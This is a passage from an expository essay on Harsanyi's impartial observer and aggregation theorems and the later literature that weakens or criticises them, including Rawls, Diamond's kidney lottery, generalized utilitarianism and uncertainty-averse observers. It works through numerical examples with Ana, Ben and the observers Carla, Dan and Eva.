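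Mongin calls the proof mathematically trivial, so the argument's strength depends on its premises. The theorem sums people's utilities because it assumes that the observer maximizes von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility, and an expected value is a probability-weighted sum. The weights are equal because the observer has an equal chance of being each person.

Suppose Carla's extended preferences assign these numbers to Ana's and Ben's positions:

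| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State y | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Carla morally prefers x, although average welfare is higher in y. The original welfare figures are 4 and 4 in x and 0 and 9 in y, and her numbers are their square roots. These numbers represent which gambles she would take, but whether the numbers in the theorem measure welfare is a separate question. If she had a probability p of being Ben in y, and would otherwise be Ana, y would be worth 3p to her, compared with 2 for x. She would prefer y only if her chance of being Ben were above two thirds, so an even chance isn't enough.

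Gustafsson and Kowalczyk apply the acceptance principle to lotteries as well as to social states. When Carla considers a gamble that would certainly leave her as Ana, she must rank it as Ana would. Suppose Ana gives state z a utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (her worst outcome) to 1 (her best). If Carla puts Ana's worst outcome at 1 on her own scale and Ana's best at 6, she must put Ana in z at 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. If Ben gives z a utility of 0.3 on his own 0-to-1 scale, and Carla puts his worst and best outcomes at 2 and 12, she must put Ben in z at 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. Ana's and Ben's preferences determine everything except where their worst and best outcomes fall on Carla's scale, and she compares the two by placing those outcomes.

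But Ana's and Ben's attitudes to risk don't determine how Carla should treat a lottery between being Ana and being Ben. If Ana is cautious and Ben is bold, acceptance only makes Carla cautious about Ana's prospects and bold about Ben's.

### Average and total

With a fixed number of people, the average and the sum rank social states alike, since the average is the sum divided by that number. Carla's averages of 2 and 1.5 correspond to sums of 4 and 3. Harsanyi therefore regards the two as equivalent for most purposes other than population policy. Vickrey had the sum in mind, while Harsanyi stated his conclusion in terms of the average.

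Total and average utility can rank policies differently when a policy changes how many people exist. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a utility of 2, and a policy would bring a third person, Finn, into existence with a utility of 1. The sum rises from 4 to 5, but the average falls from 2 to about 1.67. An observer who is certain to be one of the people who exist will therefore oppose the policy, even if Finn's life would be good and nobody else would lose anything.

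Average utilitarianism also faces the "Egyptology" objection, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, then whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, avoids this by including everyone who might exist among the people the observer could turn out to be, and giving non-existence a utility of 0. Without the policy, Carla has an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Finn, who is never born, so her expected utility is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33. With the policy, it is (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.67, so she favours the policy. Because the number of potential people is fixed, averaging their utilities gives the same ranking as adding them up.

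The choice of zero now affects the result, because adding a constant to all of one person's numbers leaves the result unchanged only if that person exists in every state. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, whom Hammond discusses, set a "critical level" of utility for non-existence instead of zero. If that level were 1.5, the society without Finn would be worth about 1.83 to Carla, and she would oppose the policy again. The four premises don't determine whether the observer should consider the possibility of not existing, or how bad that would be.

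### Many impartial observers

Uniformity has less support than the other premises. Broome and Mongin argue that observers can differ about whose life they would rather have. If they can, each observer has their own v, so steps 1 to 5 still work for one observer at a time, but step 6 fails.

Suppose Dan agrees with Carla about Ana's positions but triples her numbers for Ben.

| Observer | Ana in x, Ben in x | Average for x | Ana in y, Ben in y | Average for y |
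|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| Dan | 2, 6 | 4 | 0, 9 | 4.5 |

Dan morally prefers y. His numbers fit Ana's preference for x and Ben's preference for y as well as Carla's do, and he too gives himself an even chance of being either person. Both observers think Ana loses 2 in the move from x to y, but Carla thinks Ben gains 1 and Dan thinks Ben gains 3. If Dan had only doubled Ben's numbers, x and y would have tied.

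What survives is a result that Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. Each observer i ranks social states by

wᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ uᵢⱼ(x),

where uᵢⱼ represents j's preferences on a scale that depends on i. Everyone adds up utilities, but they don't all get the same totals. Mongin points out that Harsanyi's own exposition in 1977 may suggest that the other three premises are enough for a single formula, which is not so.

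Hammond, following Pattanaik, calls Harsanyi's independence from the observer "spurious", because people's own preferences don't fix the factor by which an observer multiplies each person's numbers. Given any finite set of states, no two of which Ben is indifferent between, Dan can rank them exactly as Ben does by making everyone else's factor small enough compared with Ben's. He would still satisfy the vNM premise, equal chance and acceptance.

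Observers could disagree about x and y even if Arrow and Kolm were right that everyone would rank positions alike. Let a third observer, Eva, give 4 to both positions in x, 0 to Ana in y and 9 to Ben in y. She ranks the four positions as Carla does, but her averages are 4 for x and 4.5 for y, so she chooses y. Unlike Carla, Eva is willing to risk being Ana for an even chance of being Ben. Justifying uniformity therefore requires showing that well-informed people would share an attitude to risk as well as a ranking of lives.

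The observers still agree on some comparisons. If everybody in society prefers one state to another, so does every observer, because every term in the average is higher. Observers who rank positions alike, such as Carla and Eva, also agree whenever the grading principle ranks two states, since the higher-ranked state has the larger sum on any common scale.

For the remaining disagreements, Pattanaik suggested applying a second theorem of Harsanyi's, the aggregation theorem, to the observers' moral rankings. This theorem derives a weighted sum from the requirement that society respect unanimous preferences. Mongin doubts that unanimity should settle differences between moral judgements so directly, though it may be reasonable to defer to people when they all want the same thing for themselves.

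### Why the chances should be equal

To defend the equal chance premise, Harsanyi first equated impartiality with ignorance of one's own position. He then said that a person would be ignorant in this way if he had the same chance of getting each position.

Mongin finds neither step logically compelling. Smith's spectator knows who he is and can still be impartial, so the first step, from impartiality to ignorance, doesn't have to follow. Mongin thinks the second step, from ignorance to equal chances, is especially easy to criticise. It relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied by treating possibilities as equally likely when there was no reason to expect one more than another.

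A familiar objection to this principle is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose that in one society all ten people have a utility of 5, and in another, one rich person has 20 and nine poor people have 2 each. An observer who treats all ten people as equally likely values the second society at (20 + 18)/10 = 3.8 and prefers the first. An observer who thinks "I will be either rich or poor, and I have no idea which" values it at (20 + 2)/2 = 11 and prefers the second. Complete ignorance gives the observer no reason to count people rather than classes. Counting people seems obviously right, presumably because each of them matters, but that is a moral reason.

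In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls objected that there is no objective ground for assuming an equal chance of being anybody, since the assumption is "not founded upon known features of one's society". He concluded that people in the original position should not use probabilities at all. They also know less than Harsanyi's observer. Daskal (2015) explains in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that they lack the information to judge how common different social roles are. They therefore couldn't work out their chance of being poor even if they were equally likely to be anyone.

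Harsanyi replied in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975) that Rawls's maximin rule leads to absurd decisions, and that people in the original position should maximise expected utility instead. His examples, which Daskal cites, include crossing a road and travelling by plane. Because both can kill you, someone who looked only at the worst outcome would stay at home, however slight the danger and however good the reason for the journey.

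Harsanyi's examples show that maximin is a bad rule for everyday life, and Rawls agreed. He thought it suited only choices with unusual features, one of which is that the chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities. Choices about road travel lack this feature, because we know roughly how dangerous roads are. The examples don't show that an observer who uses probabilities should assign equal ones.

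A Bayesian, who thinks that rational choices always reflect some probabilities, can object to Rawls in another way. Carla has to choose even if she refuses to name a probability. If her utilities are those in the first table and she chooses x, she is acting as if her chance of being Ben were no more than two thirds. If she would choose x however large Ben's gain was, she is acting as if she were certain to be Ana.

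Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi here. Rawls rejected probabilities partly because he thought they would require Laplace's principle, a reason they call spurious. They are right that one can use probabilities without that principle, but this helps Harsanyi less than it seems to, because the observer is then free to choose unequal probabilities. Mongin stresses that standard Bayesian theory requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent. Carla could give herself an 80% chance of being Ben. State y would then be worth 2.4 to her and x only 2, so she would choose y. Ben's utility would count four times as much as Ana's in her moral judgement, although she had broken no rule of reasoning under ignorance.

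Equal chances could instead express a requirement of equal treatment. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk formulate the premise in terms of what a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if he "had an equal chance of taking anyone's place", and they find it plausible as an expression of ethical impartiality. On this reading, Rawls's complaint about evidence does not apply. No evidence that the chances are equal is needed, because the thought experiment stipulates them to give each person's utility the same weight.

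Mongin thinks this reading makes the argument much less interesting. The vNM premise already goes a long way towards assuming that we should add utilities, and equal chance would now assume equal weights, so the theorem would hardly seem like an argument for utilitarianism. He also sees a tension between equal treatment and ignorance. The observer ranks other people's positions only because he doesn't know which will be his, so a defender of equal treatment still has to assume ignorance and explain why the two belong together. Mongin prefers to rely on ignorance alone. The weights may then be unequal and differ between observers, which he admits some readers will find unpalatable. He has worked out a version of the theorem that uses subjective probabilities.

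Letting Carla use her own probabilities of being each person keeps the argument free of moral assumptions, but it has a serious drawback. Her belief that she is unlikely to be Ana doesn't justify counting Ana a quarter as much as Ben. Most people who find the device persuasive probably do so because it seems to give everyone the same consideration, which supports the equal-treatment reading. That reading doesn't assume all of utilitarianism, since leximin also treats people equally, in the sense that exchanging Ana's and Ben's positions makes no difference to it. Harsanyi differs in expressing equal treatment as a lottery and having the observer evaluate the lottery by its expected utility.

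Moehler (2018) also regards the dispute as a moral one. Rawls rejects equal chances to protect the separateness of persons, while Harsanyi accepts them because he is committed to an impersonal social interest. Moehler concludes that neither wins, because formal methods can't determine which ideal a decision rule ought to represent.

Daskal thinks that the fundamental disagreement is about continuity, one of the four vNM conditions, rather than about probabilities. Suppose that enslaving one person would make everyone else in a society slightly better off. With a million people, equal chances give the observer a one-in-a-million risk of being the slave. Continuity ensures that utilities are ordinary numbers, so in a large enough society the small gains outweigh this risk and the observer accepts slavery. A Rawlsian can agree that the chances are equal and still refuse, because they think no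 chance of being enslaved, however small, is worth taking for a slight gain.

Daskal considers rejecting continuity the most natural reply for a Rawlsian, but he doubts that the reply applies widely. He thinks it makes sense that people take painkillers for mild headaches despite a slim risk to the projects they care about most. He argues that rejecting continuity fails as a defence of the difference principle, though it may vindicate part of Rawls's first principle of justice, which protects basic liberties.

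## Weaker and more general versions of the observer theorem

Harsanyi's premises require the observer, Carla, to rank every possible lottery over positions and to give herself an equal chance of being each person. She also has to treat the imaginary risk of being born as Ben exactly like the real risks that Ben faces. Later economists relaxed these strong requirements to see how much of the theorem would still hold.

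### Fewer lotteries

The vNM premise covers many lotteries that are irrelevant to policy, such as a 3% chance of being Ana in x and a 97% chance of being Ben in y. *An informationally parsimonious impartial observer theorem* (Karni and Weymark 1998) proves a version in which the observer needs preferences only between lotteries that give her an equal chance of being each person. Carla then never has to compare being Ana for certain with being Ben for certain.

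The observer's choices still show how she compares gains, because she prefers an even chance of either position in y to an even chance of either position in x only if she thinks Ben gains more than Ana loses. Her choices don't show how she compares levels of welfare, but this doesn't weaken the theorem, because utilitarianism doesn't need those comparisons.

Safra and Weissengrin (2003), in *Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem with a restricted domain*, showed that another small set of lotteries, the constant extended lotteries, is enough for the theorem. In these, the observer faces the same social state, or the same lottery over states, whoever she turns out to be. Carla may consider a 30% chance of being Ana in x and a 70% chance of being Ben in x, but she doesn't have to consider the odd prospect in which x comes about if she is Ana and y if she is Ben.

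Both results weaken the complaint that nobody could have so many preferences. They do not reduce disagreement between observers, because Carla and Dan could disagree just as much about the remaining lotteries.

### Working out the observer's probabilities

When an observer is free to choose her own probabilities, we can't infer them from her moral ranking. In the earlier example, Carla gave herself an 80% chance of being Ben, which made x worth 2 to her and y worth 2.4. An observer who kept even chances but multiplied Ana's numbers by 0.4 and Ben's by 1.6 would get the same values. So we can't tell from Carla's ranking whether she expects to be Ben or thinks that Ben has more at stake.

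Mongin solves this with a method that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann developed in 1963 for measuring a person's subjective probabilities. Carla makes two sets of comparisons. In one, she compares lotteries that state her chance of being each person. In the other, she compares plans that specify what each person would get but not her chance of being any of them. An axiom called probabilistic consistency requires the two sets to agree whenever she considers only what one person gets. Any difference when she considers several people at once must come from the probabilities she supplied herself.

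Suppose the observer's choices with stated chances of being Ana or Ben show that Ana's loss in the move from x to y counts for 2 and Ben's gain counts for 1. Suppose also that she is indifferent between x and y when nobody states the chances. Then twice her probability of being Ana must equal her probability of being Ben, so she gives herself a two-thirds chance of being Ben.

Mongin proves that this procedure yields exactly one set of probabilities for each observer, as long as everybody in society cares about something. The weights in the observer's sum are then no longer arbitrary, but they are usually unequal, and they differ between observers even if all have the same extended preferences. This means Pattanaik's suggestion for settling disagreements does not work, because Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not extend to people whose subjective probabilities differ.

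Mongin also sketches an observer who knows how often the influences that shape each person's tastes occur and uses these objective frequencies as probabilities. All such observers would use the same weights, but someone with a rare upbringing would count for less than someone with a common one. This is hard to accept as impartiality in the ordinary sense, as Mongin acknowledges.

Karni (1998), in *Impartiality*, obtained equal weights in a similar framework. According to Mongin, he used a special axiom that makes the observer give everybody the same probability, and defended it on moral grounds. Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, point out that each person's weight in Karni's result depends on the distance between that person's best and worst outcomes. This weighting is close to scoring everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, so it too assumes that the best outcome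 is equally good for everybody. Equal weights still involve comparisons between people. *Impartiality and interpersonal comparisons of variations in well-being* derives such comparisons from the demand for "equal treatment of equal claims".

### Diamond's objection

In all these versions, the observer still values a social state by its expected utility. The American economist Peter Diamond objected to this in a comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). He was criticising the aggregation theorem, but his objection also applies to the impartial observer.

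Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Ana and Ben need it equally. Each has a utility of 4 with the kidney and 0 without it. The hospital could give it to Ana, or it could toss a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance. But an observer with an even chance of being either person has a half chance of getting the kidney under both policies. Each policy gives her an expected utility of 2, so she must be indifferent between them.

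Societies often seem to agree with Diamond. They have used lotteries to choose conscripts and to allocate kidney machines, school places and public housing.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted random choice made anything fairer. Even if it did, he argued, we would not need to toss a coin, because the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child, including Ben, an equal chance of being each person.

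I don't find this reply convincing. If Ben loses a coin toss, the hospital can truthfully tell him that he might have won. If it gives the kidney to Ana outright, it can only tell him that he might have been Ana, which is doubtful. Harsanyi needs a reason to treat the great lottery, which is part of a thought experiment, as equivalent to a coin toss that would really happen.

### Real and imaginary lotteries

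In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009, final version 2010), Grant, Kajii and colleagues made this equivalence an explicit assumption and worked out what happens without it. They distinguish two kinds of lottery. An outcome lottery, written ℓ, gives the probabilities of different social states and describes risks that people really face, which they call "life chances". An identity lottery, written z, gives the observer a probability zᵢ of being each person i and describes imaginary "accidents of birth". The observer ranks pairs (z, ℓ), in which she faces the same outcome lottery whoever she is.

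Their main axioms are:

- **Acceptance:** the acceptance principle holds for outcome lotteries as well as for social states.
- **Independence for individuals:** each person's preferences between outcome lotteries satisfy the independence condition.
- **Independence for the observer:** the observer's preferences satisfy independence when she mixes identity lotteries.

They also assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that no outcome lottery is better for some people without being worse for someone else. The last assumption sets aside choices that the Pareto principle already settles. The observer must then value each pair by

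V(z, ℓ) = Σ zᵢφᵢ(Uᵢ(ℓ)),

where Uᵢ(ℓ) is person i's own expected utility and each φᵢ is an increasing function. This form is called generalized utilitarianism. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Because the observer's preferences satisfy independence for identity lotteries, we can write V(z, ℓ) as a probability-weighted average Σ zᵢVᵢ(ℓ). Here Vᵢ(ℓ) is the value to her of being i for certain and facing ℓ.
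2. By acceptance, Vᵢ ranks outcome lotteries exactly as person i does.
3. Because person i's preferences satisfy independence, the expected utility Uᵢ also ranks outcome lotteries as i does.
4. Two functions that rank everything alike can differ only by an increasing transformation, so Vᵢ(ℓ) = φᵢ(Uᵢ(ℓ)).

These steps do not require φᵢ to be linear. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which every φᵢ is linear, meaning that φᵢ changes only the zero and unit of person i's scale.

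The original figures for x and y now represent Ana's and Ben's own vNM utilities, and the observer has an even chance of being either of them. The table shows how two observers value these states and the hospital's two policies. One observer's φ leaves utilities unchanged, while the other's takes their square root.

| Option | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Value with φ linear | Value with φ the square root |
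|---|---|---|---|---|
| State x | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| State y | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Kidney to Ana | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Coin toss for the kidney | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

The linear observer chooses y and doesn't care whether the hospital tosses a coin, while the other observer chooses x and prefers the coin toss. Both respect Ana's and Ben's preferences, including those between gambles.

Square roots favour the coin toss because the square root is a concave function, meaning that each further unit of utility adds less to it. Grant and colleagues show exactly which preference corresponds to concavity. Suppose Carla thinks that being Ana without the kidney is just as bad as being Ben without it, and compare two ways of giving her a half chance of having it:

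- She is Ana for certain, and a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben gets the kidney.
- Ana gets the kidney for certain, and a coin toss decides whether Carla is Ana or Ben.

An observer has a preference for life chances if they always like the real lottery at least as much as the imaginary one. Grant and colleagues prove that an observer has this preference exactly when every φᵢ is concave.

If the observer is always indifferent between life chances and accidents of birth, every φᵢ is linear and we are back to Harsanyi's weighted sum. With this indifference axiom, we no longer have to assume independence for individuals, because it follows. Harsanyi never stated the axiom separately, but it is part of his version of independence, which also covers comparisons where one side mixes identities and the other mixes outcomes.

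Harsanyi's result follows without such comparisons if the observer satisfies independence for each kind of lottery separately, there are at least three people, and their preferences are varied enough. Grant and colleagues construct a counterexample for the case of two people. In this approach, the observer's independence for outcome lotteries is a substantial assumption, since she doesn't face those lotteries as herself.

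A concave φ answers Diamond's objection by favouring equal chances, but people who have equal chances can still end up very unequal. Whichever policy the hospital chooses, one person gets the kidney and the other doesn't. Suppose the coin has landed in Ana's favour. Ana's expected utility is now 4 and Ben's is 0, so by the same formula a new toss would be better than letting Ana have the kidney. To avoid tossing coins forever, the observer has to count the chance Ben has already had, which the formula doesn't allow for.

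### People who dislike risk to different degrees

The functions φᵢ can also differ from person to person, which matters when people have different attitudes to risk. Suppose Ana and Ben could each receive some share of an inheritance, and Carla thinks that being Ana with a given share is as good as being Ben with the same share. For Ana, a half chance of the whole inheritance is as good as half of it for certain. For Ben, who is more cautious, it is only as good as a third for certain.

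If Carla accepts these preferences, she must prefer to face the gamble as Ana, because facing it as Ana is as good as having half, while facing it as Ben is only as good as having a third. But Harsanyi's formula implies that she is indifferent. She finds having everything equally good as either person, and having nothing equally bad, so a half chance of each must have the same expected value whoever she is.

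Generalized utilitarianism removes the conflict. If Ana and Ben each have a utility of 1 for the whole inheritance and 0 for nothing, the gamble gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Carla can then use a different φ for each person, with φ(0.5) equal to 1/2 for Ana and 1/3 for Ben.

Respecting Ben's caution can count against fairness. If Carla has an even chance of being either person, tossing a coin for the whole inheritance is worth (1/2 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.42, to her. Giving it to one of them outright is worth 0.5, so she now prefers not to toss. Grant and colleagues describe an extreme case in which everyone hates real risks but the observer hardly minds imaginary ones, so she might prefer a society in which people's fates were settled by the time they were born.

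An observer who doesn't care which person faces a risk of this kind must use the same φ for everybody. That φ can still be concave, so she can care about fairness. But an observer who treats accidents of birth and life chances as equivalent has to ignore both fairness and differences in attitudes to risk.

Observers who agree about how well off each person would be with any outcome lottery can still use different φs, just as Carla and Eva ranked the positions alike but chose differently between x and y.

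### An observer without precise probabilities

Grant and colleagues keep Harsanyi's assumption, which Rawls rejected, that the observer has definite probabilities of being each person. To allow for both views, Gajdos and Kandil represent the observer's information as a set of probability distributions. If Carla knows that her chance of being Ben is between 40% and 60%, the set contains every distribution in that range. If she knows nothing, it contains every possible distribution, including the one in which she is certain to be Ana.

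They assume that the observer is averse to uncertainty, or at least doesn't like it. When she finds two plans equally good, she must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. With some further axioms, a completely ignorant observer values an outcome lottery ℓ by

V(ℓ) = θ × (lowest Vᵢ(ℓ)) + (1 − θ) × (average Vᵢ(ℓ)),

where Vᵢ is person i's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the observer. The lowest utility enters because the worst distribution in the set is the one that makes her the worst-off person for certain. If θ = 0 we get Harsanyi's rule, and if θ = 1 we get maximin.

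To apply this to x and y, suppose that the best possible state for each person gives 10 on the original scale and the worst gives 0. State x is then worth 0.4 to every observer, and y is worth 0.45(1 − θ). The two are equal when θ is 1/9, so an observer with any higher θ chooses x. A fairly mild aversion to uncertainty therefore reverses Harsanyi's verdict.

Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality, understood as ignorance, isn't enough to choose between Rawls and Harsanyi. They think both extremes are unattractive. An observer with θ = 1 would be at least as willing to be the worst-off person for certain as to remain ignorant of who she is, which they find very implausible. They recommend an intermediate value of θ but don't say which. If θ only reflects how much a particular observer dislikes uncertainty, it is unclear why θ should determine how much extra weight society gives to the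 worst off.

The rule also depends on the scale from 0 to 1, which comes from an axiom that everyone could, in some possible state, be as well off as anyone else. Gajdos and Kandil consider the objection that a disabled person may be unable to reach the same level as others. They reply that the possible states should include one in which that person isn't disabled. The scale therefore depends on how wide a range of possibilities we include. They first describe the axiom as conveying "a notion of impartiality" and later as a purely epistemic assumption that has nothing to do with impartiality. The first description seems more accurate, since the axiom determines how much one person's gains count against another's.

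In Diamond's original example, their rule favours the coin toss whenever θ is above 0. If getting the kidney is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, giving it to Ana has a value of (1 − θ)/2 and tossing a coin has a value of 1/2. But if a third person, Finn, will have 0 whatever the hospital does, both policies are worth (1 − θ)/3 and the observer is indifferent again, as Gajdos and Kandil admit. Generalized utilitarianism with square roots still favours the coin toss in this case, by about 0.47 to 0.33. Gajdos and Kandil also concede that Grant and colleagues' answer to Diamond is deeper than theirs, because it identifies the equivalence of the two kinds of lottery as the source of the problem.

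*The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty* (Berens and Chochua, 2017) extends Harsanyi's theorem to cases where the members of society, like the observer, face uncertainty and have their own beliefs about a policy's effects.

Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that when a society departs from expected utility, we can infer from its preferences how it compares people's welfare. Suppose we know how a society ranks all lotteries over social states and that it follows a mixture of the average and the lowest utility. Ana's gains count for more than Ben's as long as she is worse off, and his count for more once she overtakes him. The society regards them as equally well off at the point where the extra weight passes from one to the other. If the society only adds up utilities, there is no such point, and we can't separate people's weights from their utilities. Mononen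 proves that, under fairly general conditions, pure utilitarianism is the only mixture of this kind with that problem.

This lets us observe comparisons between people without anyone having to imagine being someone else, but only after the society has decided how to rank the lotteries. Its members would still have to judge whether Ana is worse off than Ben before they could apply the rule.

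## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains a second theorem, in which there is no observer at all. Nobody imagines being Ana or Ben, and nobody has a chance of turning out to be either of them. The theorem starts from people's own preferences and from society's, which can be the moral ranking of anyone who tries to judge on everybody's behalf. It has three premises:

- **Individuals:** each person's preferences between lotteries over social states meet the vNM conditions.
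- **Society:** society's preferences between these lotteries meet them too.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Take any vNM utilities u₁, …, uₙ for the n people and W for society. The conclusion is that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every state x,

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

Harsanyi thought that this theorem reveals less about the nature of morality than the impartial observer theorem does, but that its philosophical assumptions are much weaker, "almost trivial". Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, complains that some readers confuse the two theorems.

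### A proof with five states

Suppose that Ana and Ben have the vNM utilities in the table, which adds states o, a and b to the familiar x and y. We set society's utility for o at 0 and write its utilities for a and b as 10α and 10β.

| State | Ana | Ben | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 10 | 0 | 10α |
| b | 0 | 10 | 10β |
| x | 4 | 4 | ? |
| y | 0 | 9 | ? |

1. A lottery with a 40% chance of a, a 40% chance of b and a 20% chance of o has an expected utility of 4 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Both are therefore indifferent between this lottery and x.
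2. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent too.
3. The lottery's expected utility for society is 0.4 × 10α + 0.4 × 10β, so W(x) = 4α + 4β.
4. In the same way, y is as good for both people as a 90% chance of b and a 10% chance of o, so W(y) = 9β.

If a state gave Ana 7 and Ben 8, the chances of a and b would have to add up to 150%. We can halve the chances and compare an even chance of that state or o with a lottery that gives a 35% chance of a, a 40% chance of b and a 25% chance of o. This yields 7α + 8β. For each additional person, we need one more state like a or b.

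Pareto indifference is a stronger assumption in this proof than its wording suggests, because it applies to lotteries as well as states. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of o or a state in which Ana and Ben both have 10, and another gives an even chance of a or b. Each person has a half chance of 10 in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between them. But the first lottery always leaves Ana and Ben equal, while the second always leaves one of them with 10 and the other with nothing. Someone who cares about equality of outcomes can therefore accept the Pareto principle for states and reject it for lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who use a similar pair of lotteries in their own proof, list several philosophers who take that view.

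Pareto indifference also allows α and β to be negative. A society that prefers people to do badly is still indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. The strong Pareto condition excludes this. Since a is better than o for Ana and no worse for Ben, society must prefer a to o, so α must be positive.

### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

The proof depends on states such as a and b, in which only one person's utility changes. Harsanyi's proof also relied on such states, but he didn't state the assumption until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit the philosopher Michael Resnik with first pointing out the gap, in 1983. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007), in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism*, credit Zoltan Domotor with correcting the proof in 1979.

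The theorem holds without the assumption. Pareto indifference makes society's utility depend only on the list of individual utilities. Since every utility of a lottery is an average over its outcomes, this dependence must be linear, so society's utility can be written as a weighted sum of individual utilities. However, more than one set of weights may fit. Suppose that x and y are the only states and that society's utility is one unit higher for x than for y. The weights must then satisfy 4α − 5β = 1, and we could choose 1.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben, or 4 and 3, or even −1 for both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider Harsanyi's assumption harmless because ethical theory can consider states that are merely possible.

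### Where the weights come from

With the five states, society prefers y if 9β is greater than 4α + 4β. If the weights are equal, society prefers y, by 9 to 8. If Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, society prefers x, by 12 to 9. Both societies satisfy all three premises, so the theorem doesn't settle the disagreement about x and y.

A weight also has meaning only relative to the scale it goes with. If we halve Ben's numbers and double his weight, society's ranking stays the same. We can even build the weights into everyone's scales and write society's utility as an unweighted sum, so a formula without weights is no evidence that society treats people equally.

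Mongin argues that we can't repair this by requiring the formula to be symmetrical. Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so the formula could be symmetrical only by luck. Mongin therefore considers rules that work for every possible set of vNM utilities, as Arrow's rules work for every set of rankings. If we add Arrow's independence condition, each person's weight must stay the same whatever utilities people have, and anonymity makes everyone's weight equal. For example, a rule that counts Ana twice ranks x above y, by 12 to 9. If Ana and Ben exchange utilities, x still gets 12 but y gets 18, so the ranking reverses, which anonymity forbids. But a rule of this kind takes the utilities as given, so somebody must already have put Ana's and Ben's on a common scale.

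Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons between people or produces them:

- Broome thinks it presupposes them. Society must rank every pair of states, so it has to decide whether Ben's gain outweighs Ana's loss.
- Richard Jeffrey thought in 1971 that it produces them. If a fair society is indifferent between x and y, then 4α = 5β, which shows that Ana's loss and Ben's gain are equally large.
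- Jacob Nebel argued in 2022 that it does neither, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. The terms in the sum measure how much each person's utility matters morally, so nobody has added Ana's welfare to Ben's.

Harsanyi's view was close to Nebel's. He thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if comparing people's gains, just as a rational gambler must act as if every event had a probability, whether or not the facts support the numbers.

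Jeffrey's approach lets us derive comparisons from a ranking we already trust, but it doesn't help someone who needs the comparisons to find out which ranking is fair. Mongin thinks the theorem is most useful against people who accept its premises but refuse to compare gains, or who follow Rawls. He proves that if society's ranking depends only on people's utilities, the independence condition for society is equivalent to the invariance condition that allows comparisons of gains but not of levels.

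If we can already compare levels of welfare, one more principle settles the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk propose that two states are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. A rise from one level to another must then add the same amount to society's utility, whoever enjoys it. This causes a problem in the inheritance example, where equal shares leave Ana and Ben equally well off but Ben is more cautious. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, each gains 1 from the whole inheritance, so their weights must be equal. But half the inheritance is worth 0.5 on Ana's scale and more than that on Ben's, so with equal weights the same rise in welfare adds more to society's utility when Ben enjoys it. The principle and the theorem's premises can all hold only if everyone has the same attitude to risk towards welfare, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it incredible that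 everyone does.

### Weights from context

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, try to set the weights without comparing welfare. They start from Harsanyi's theorem and add conditions about which options may influence society's ranking. One version sets each person's utility to 0 for their worst option on the current menu and 1 for their best, then adds up the utilities. The other uses each person's worst and best among all possible options instead.

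An example they take from the economist David Pearce shows how much this choice matters. In one state, four children have 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. In the other, the four have 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these two states are the only options, the first version scores them 4 and 1, so it ranks the state in which the fifth child dies higher. If we also consider possible states in which one of the other four dies, losing a toy hardly changes their scores, and the totals become 4 for the first state and nearly 5 for the second.

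The second version gives the better answer here, but its result depends on which states count as possible. With the five states above, Ana and Ben both have scales from 0 to 10, so x scores 0.8 and y scores 0.9. If there is also a possible state in which Ben has 20, his numbers are halved, so x scores 0.6 and y scores 0.45, even though x and y themselves haven't changed.

### Combining the rankings of many observers

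Pattanaik suggested using the aggregation theorem to settle disputes between impartial observers. He distinguished people's private preferences, their moral preferences, and society's preferences. We can treat Carla's and Dan's moral rankings as the individual preferences in the theorem. If society meets the vNM conditions and is indifferent whenever both observers are, it must rank states by a weighted sum of their moral utilities.

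In the earlier example, Carla's averages were 2 for x and 1.5 for y, and Dan's were 4 and 4.5. If we add them with equal weights, x and y tie at 6. If we first halve Dan's numbers, which changes none of his judgements, x wins by 4 to 3.75. So the problem of weights arises again for observers, and solving it requires comparing how strongly Carla and Dan hold their moral views. We can't give every observer an equal say until their scales have a common unit.

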